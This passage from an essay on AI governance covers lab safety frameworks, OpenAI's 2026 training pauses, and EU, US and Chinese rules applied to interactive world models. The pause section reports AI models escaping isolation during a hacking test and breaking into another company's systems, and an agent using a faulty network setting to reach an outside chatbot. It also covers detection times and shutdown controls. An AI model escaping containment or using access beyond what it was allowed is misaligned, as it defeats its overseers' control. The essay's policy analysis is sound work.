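OpenAI's rules would be no more likely to stop a world model. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In that version, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage policies. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. A committee of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also concentrates on catastrophic dangers, such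 as biological weapons and automated AI research.

This narrow focus is reasonable for preventing catastrophes, since a framework that treated copying a video game character as seriously as making a nerve agent would be useless. But Google could follow every rule in the document and still release a world model that often showed users disturbing scenes.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Even for the dangers their rules cover, companies have left themselves some room to respond to careless rivals. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the safeguards on other public models. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and has few protections. It can also accept weaker protection for its model weights if this matches what others apply to similar models. A rival's carelessness isn't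 enough on its own to justify a release, since Google also weighs the scale of the release and the strength of its own safeguards. But Google's framework doesn't require it to announce that a rival's behaviour influenced its decision.

OpenAI imposed stricter conditions on itself in 2025. It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. First it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

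In 2024 Anthropic adopted a similar clause, which allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its promise to halt training whenever its safeguards fell short.

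The argument for these clauses is that safeguards can be expensive without protecting anyone. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If every would-be attacker can use a rival's unprotected model, a company with safeguards pays for them, loses customers and prevents no attacks. Google writes of its own framework that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

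A matching clause could even discourage carelessness. In the repeated version of the two-firm game, B has a reason to wait because A will stop waiting if B doesn't. This works only if B knows about the clause and believes that A will use it. OpenAI's version is better suited to this than Google's because OpenAI promised to announce any change publicly.

Critics can answer that one model may be easier to misuse than another with the same capabilities. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a sexual scene of someone they know. An open-weight world model can generate it, but only 200 of them have the hardware and patience to run the model. If Google then removed the filter that blocks such scenes from an app that works in any browser, the other 800 could make them too. Google would have increased the harm fivefold without releasing any new capability.

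Small increases in risk also compound. If five companies in turn each accept a 10 per cent increase in the total risk, it rises by 61 per cent. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but that limit depends on the least careful company in the industry. A company that wants to release also has an incentive to overestimate how dangerous its rival's product already is.

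OpenAI's public declaration is the most useful part of any of these clauses, because it gives outsiders something to check. Developers of explorable worlds could adopt the same rule for ordinary filters, even though no framework requires it. Under that rule, if Runway started allowing public figures because Google did, Runway would have to say so and show that its remaining restrictions were still tighter than Google's.

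### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company under heavy competition can slow down. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped the controls isolating them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its newest model's training for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused AI development over safety.

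A capability test also contributed to the decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model needed stronger safeguards as a result. In this case, a test result had a consequence under rules the company had published more than a year earlier.

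The second pause began on September 20. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an AI agent in training found a faulty network setting and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Automatic monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

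OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the resulting rules. As 日本時事新聞 explains, a model now passes through three stages: isolated research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. It needs a safety review before each move, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. A central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI wants safety cases to support such decisions, but admits in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that they are still an "aspirational north star" and will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation.

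Outsiders could see more of this than usual. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July break-in. But both investigations came after the incident, and OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model passes its reviews.

The pauses were also short, and OpenAI didn't obviously lose customers over them. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 Astra was on sale and using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI has nevertheless complained of great cost and delays to its research. Both could be true, because a laboratory can fall behind in research while its current product sells well.

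Anthropic looked at its own evidence and decided differently, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right, but an outsider would struggle to tell from two long documents, written to different standards, whether its models were safer than OpenAI's or its rules were looser.

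OpenAI has since asked for shared rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by laboratories and for governments to change their incentives. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a further proposal that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. It did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would qualify to cross it.

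Agreed thresholds would make companies' results comparable, which their separate frameworks do not. However, the thresholds would apply only to systems that might exceed human abilities, so they would not cover Genie 4 or GWM Worlds 2. For world models, the pauses mainly show that a large company with a popular product can withstand a delay of a few weeks.

### Staff, customers and investors

Some employees judged the companies' changes inadequate. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

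Robinson was responsible for the reports and knew how the company used them. That makes the departure particularly relevant to published evaluations, but it doesn't establish that any particular test was invalid. People with the same worries also draw different conclusions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade, but considered current models low-risk.

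On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed to safety-minded staff in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough skilled people followed this advice, companies would struggle to hire, which would give them a stronger reason to be careful. But those who left could no longer run the tests or argue for delaying a release. Their departure would also affect a company less if it could easily replace them. Bengio and the staff who resigned were concerned with the most capable AI systems, so their criticism doesn't show that Google or Runway tested a world model badly.

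Outside ratings are meant to let customers and investors apply pressure too. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven AI companies. Anthropic received C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C− and xAI D. The grades are public and easy to compare, but they cover each company's overall approach to safety, and the panel didn't assess Runway or Decart. The grades also had no obvious financial effect on xAI, which raised a large funding round six months later. Investors may have expected xAI to grow despite its grade, or may never have looked at the grades.

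Customers do sometimes react when a company takes a visible stand. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and its Claude app then rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States. That was a public dispute with the government, which customers can follow much more easily than a failure rate in a model card. But Grok's downloads also rose during the scandal over its sexualised images.

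Business customers are more likely than individual subscribers to act on test results. A studio that uses Genie 4 in a children's game risks its reputation if a character undresses, and it will probably spend far more than any single subscriber. Before signing, it can ask Google for failure rates, run a few thousand test sessions itself, and choose another supplier if the failure rates are too high.

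## Whether law and liability can offset the pressure

A games studio can refuse to buy a model that fails its tests, but many of the people the model could harm aren't customers. Law can make a company take them into account. Fines and damages make the company bear a larger share of the harm. A duty or waiting period that binds every competitor reduces what a company gains from a head start, because nobody can legally get ahead by skipping it.

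Both can be added to the two-firm example. Let F be the fine for a careless release and π the probability that a regulator imposes it. Waiting then pays whenever:

sH + πF > g

With g at 3 and sH at 1.5, the expected fine πF has to exceed 1.5. If regulators punish one careless release in ten, the fine must be more than 15, nearly twice the 8 that a firm earns by releasing alone. If the law instead forbade both firms to release before a certain date, a firm that cheated would still gain 1.5, but everyone could see the release. If regulators punished 90 per cent of early releases, a fine of about 1.7 would be enough to deter them, and both firms would earn 5 instead of 3.5. Launch dates are much easier to police than the quality of a filter, but few existing rules restrict them.

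### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system or model on the European market. It gives "deployer" its own meaning, a person or organisation that uses a system professionally.

Some duties apply only to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on the first Genie reports about 10.7 billion parameters and 942 billion tokens of training data. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 6 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. Genie 4 produces larger pictures, as well as sound and speech, so its training very likely took at least twice as many operations, enough to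 cross the threshold. Google could still argue that the model lacks "significant generality", but that would be hard to reconcile with promoting world models for games, film, teaching and robotics.

If Genie 4 qualifies, Google has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Google has to test the model's safety, including by trying to break its safeguards, only if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing it. Google hasn't published Genie 4's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it exceeds that threshold. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2, 2026.

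For models that do pose systemic risk, European regulators have also addressed the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July the Commission's AI Office told companies that had signed its code of practice that they could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. If the Office checks the evidence, a careless company would be less likely to cause its rivals to relax their safeguards in this way.

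The duty to mark synthetic content applies much more clearly to world models. In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) treats virtual reality as video, and describes it as a computer-generated environment that people experience and interact with in real time. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the output and make a detector available. Content that people consume immediately and nobody records, such as the images in a video game, may be exempt, but only if marking isn't technically feasible and users know that the content is artificial. Google would have trouble claiming this exemption because users of Project Genie can download recordings, and Google already watermarks everything Genie 4 generates, which suggests that marking is feasible. Since the guidelines define feasibility without regard to a provider's resources, Google's watermarking also makes the exemption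 harder for a start-up to claim.

Companies with a system on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Genie 4 went on sale in November, so it could have qualified for this extension only as an update to an older product.

Marks don't prevent much deception by themselves. A separate rule requires visible labels on deepfakes, but the European Commission notes that it binds only professional users, so a hobbyist can post a fake walk through a real street without a label. The rules on live characters are more useful. Providers must design realistic characters to disclose that they are AI by the start of a conversation and again whenever someone asks. Computer-controlled figures in single-player games are exempt if it is obvious to every user that they are AI. The exemption doesn't cover a generated character that a fraudster uses to pose as someone's grandson on a video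 call, and Runway would be responsible for building in the disclosure.

The main duties for robots do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery, which includes many robots, to separate rules that should apply by August 2028. A company that lawfully sells a single unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This adds to the advantage of launching early, which a common deadline ought to remove.

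### American and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the Commission's general-purpose threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Google has to comply because of Gemini, but Genie 4 and Runway's models probably fall below the compute threshold. SB 53 doesn't require an outside test or a waiting period, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

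The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with harm after publication. It makes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes, a crime punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. They must remove copies too, according to an official notice reprinted by the Hays Post (*FTC*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek about $53,000 per violation, and it sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. Victims can report platforms that miss the deadline to the FTC (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

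Minnesota has gone further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in July to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt, a site that covers technology policy, had no sympathy for xAI but thought the law was badly drafted and far too broad. In the United States, a law that bans a capability faces free-speech challenges, and a company can keep selling during the years of litigation.

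China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, explicitly cover virtual scenes. Providers must place a conspicuous notice on the opening screen and may repeat it during the session. They must also embed a hidden label in the file's metadata. Users can ask for a version without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep records for at least six months.

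China also comes closest to requiring a test before release. Under rules from 2023, public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an official filing. Under a technical standard introduced in 2024, developers should put at least 1,000 test prompts to the model and get acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time. The same requirements apply to every company that offers such a service to the Chinese public, so none can legally release sooner by skipping them. But the prompts cover political content that the government dislikes as well as violence and discrimination, and a model can give unacceptable answers to a tenth of them and still pass. Developers also learn little from such a test about what a world model will generate after a hundred key presses.

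### Copyright and product liability

Copyright law doesn't require a test either, but Disney's legal letter apparently led Google to block Disney characters in Project Genie before launch. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so a developer whose model copied 200 registered works could owe $30 million. Rights holders can afford to look for copies and sue. The threat of a copyright suit does much less to protect a person whose face someone has copied, because copyright covers the photograph and usually belongs to the photographer.

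Even large copyright settlements can be affordable. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, after a judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The settlement was about 0.8 per cent of the company's $183 billion valuation that September, and it came some years after the downloads had helped Anthropic build its early models.

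Product liability could cover injuries from a faulty robot, and perhaps psychological harm from a generated character. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but humiliation alone probably won't qualify.

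American law is less certain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, the maker of a chatbot app, over her son's suicide. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several similar ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Settlements increase the share of harm that developers bear, but they give the next developer little basis for predicting its own share.

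| Rule | Does it reach an interactive world model? | What must happen before release? | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Probably | Documents and a copyright policy; safety evaluation only for systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU marking duty | Yes | Working marks and a detector | €15 million or 3% |
| EU ban on non-consensual intimate material | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | Adequate safeguards, but no prescribed test | €35 million or 7% |
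| Take It Down Act | Mainly when someone publishes a recording | Nothing | Prison for the publisher; about $53,000 per violation for a platform |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | A published framework and report | $1 million per violation |
| China's labelling and generative AI rules | Yes, for public services in China | Labels; for many services, an assessment and filing | Depends on other Chinese laws |
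| US copyright | Yes | Nothing | $150,000 per work in statutory damages |
| EU product liability | Yes, for newly marketed products | Nothing | Compensation for the harm proved |

### A photograph becomes a sexual scene

Suppose a man in Lyon copies a colleague's photograph from her social media page and uploads it to a world model that a company runs on its own servers. The opening scene shows her fully dressed in an office. Over the next minute he types a series of small changes until the model shows her naked, then he moves around her in the scene.

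The AI Act didn't require a specific test before the company released the model, but its ban on nudification gives the company a strong reason to have run one. The ban has applied since December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The company breaks the ban if it designed the system to make such material. It also breaks the ban if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. The law firm Paul Weiss stresses that the ban covers general-purpose generators as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

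The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. A company can hardly demonstrate that without test results. It would probably not be found in violation if the scene appeared once and nobody could reproduce it. But a regulator would have a strong case if it followed the same steps with a consenting volunteer and produced the scene in 30 of 100 sessions, particularly if rival services blocked nearly all such attempts.

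Live generation makes the standard harder to apply. A company might cut the stream half a second after the first explicit frame, as Runway's filter does, and that may be the best anyone can currently do without adding delay. But a court could decide that a company able to hold back frames after each typed change should have done so.

The AI Act may not cover the man himself. It prohibits deployers from using a system for this purpose, but someone acting purely for private reasons isn't a deployer under the Act, so his liability depends mainly on national criminal law. The Act would cover a photographer who sold such scenes. In the United States, the Take It Down Act doesn't punish him for generating a scene of an adult if he never shows it to anyone or threatens to. Britain made creating such an image an offence in February 2026. If the photograph showed a child, generating the scene could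 be a serious crime in all of these places.

If he posts a recording, however, publishing it in the United States would be a federal crime, provided it looks real and meets the Act's other conditions, such as causing or being intended to cause harm. The social network would have to remove it within 48 hours of the colleague's request, but she would have to find it first. The company that generated the scene has no removal duty under the Act unless it also hosts users' content in the way the Act describes, which it might do by running a public gallery of worlds.

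If a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company can cut off the stream. The European ban still covers the developer that put the system on the market, though officials must consider how it was released when deciding what corrections are reasonable. A filter that users can switch off by changing one line of code is unlikely to count as adequate, because removing it requires no significant technical modification. Retraining the model on new footage probably would count as a significant modification, and the developer might have a defence if a user did that.

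### Whether the penalties would work

The colleague in this example can't sue over a scene she never learns about. But regulators don't have to wait for a victim, because the European test is whether the outcome is reproducible, and they can buy access and try to reproduce it themselves. When a victim does discover the harm, such as an injury by a robot, the new Product Liability Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right.

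So far, enforcement over generated sexual images seems to have reached users sooner than developers. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after reports from X. Victims were also suing xAI, and xAI had sued one of its users. Arrests may deter users, but they don't change the developer's incentives unless the victims' suits also succeed.

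Maximum penalties vary widely. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 80 seconds of its revenue. A penalty of 7 per cent of that revenue would be $28 billion, which no board would treat as a routine expense. Regulators usually impose far less than the maximum.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore faces a fine of at most €140,000 for breaking the ban on intimate material, and one with no turnover faces none. This protects young companies from ruin over a mistake, but the firms that most need to release early then have the least to fear from fines, and an order to withdraw the product matters more to them.

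Fines also arrive late. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its rules on online platforms, nearly two years after opening the case. A company that discounts future costs by 15 per cent a year will treat a fine four years away as 43 per cent smaller. A start-up with six months of cash may ignore it. Orders to suspend a service, such as Italy's against ChatGPT and Indonesia's against Grok, can take effect within days and take away some of the head start the firm hoped to gain.

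Foreign companies can refuse to pay fines. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, more than €90 million in total, and it resisted paying. Regulators have more influence over a company such as Google, which has European offices and customers to lose. Regulators can't recall LingBot-World from people's computers, but they can act against a business that builds a public service on it. The new product-liability rules also let a victim sue a manufacturer that puts a defective open model in its robot.

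### What common rules did for cars and aircraft

Carmakers once faced a similar problem. General Motors offered airbags as an option in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. A manufacturer that fitted them to every car would have had to charge more than its competitors for something few buyers requested. Federal rules required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, so no manufacturer could undercut the others by leaving them out. The American road-safety agency estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. But regulators first proposed such a rule in 1969, and the industry fought it for years. A rule that took that long would come too late for a product that Google replaces every year or so.

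The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can undermine safety even when companies face the same rules. Every airliner needs official certification, so Boeing couldn't beat Airbus by skipping it. Instead, it promised airlines that their pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. Boeing employees misled the regulator about a flight-control system that might have made the training necessary. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The regulator had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. A compulsory test for world models would encourage the same behaviour if Google or Runway chose the prompts and reported the scores.

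Heavy legal duties can also protect large companies from competition. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 per cent. The supplier market became about 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google gained relative to smaller firms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time without fixing this. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California does, but a start-up's unfiltered world model can humiliate someone just as badly as Google's. A publicly funded testing service shared by companies would be a better remedy, because a small company could meet the same standard without building its own laboratory.

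Several bills before the US Congress would fill some of the gaps. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the most advanced systems to go through a government evaluation programme before deployment, though its threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably exclude Genie 4. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product-liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue those who distribute them or make them intending to share them. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.
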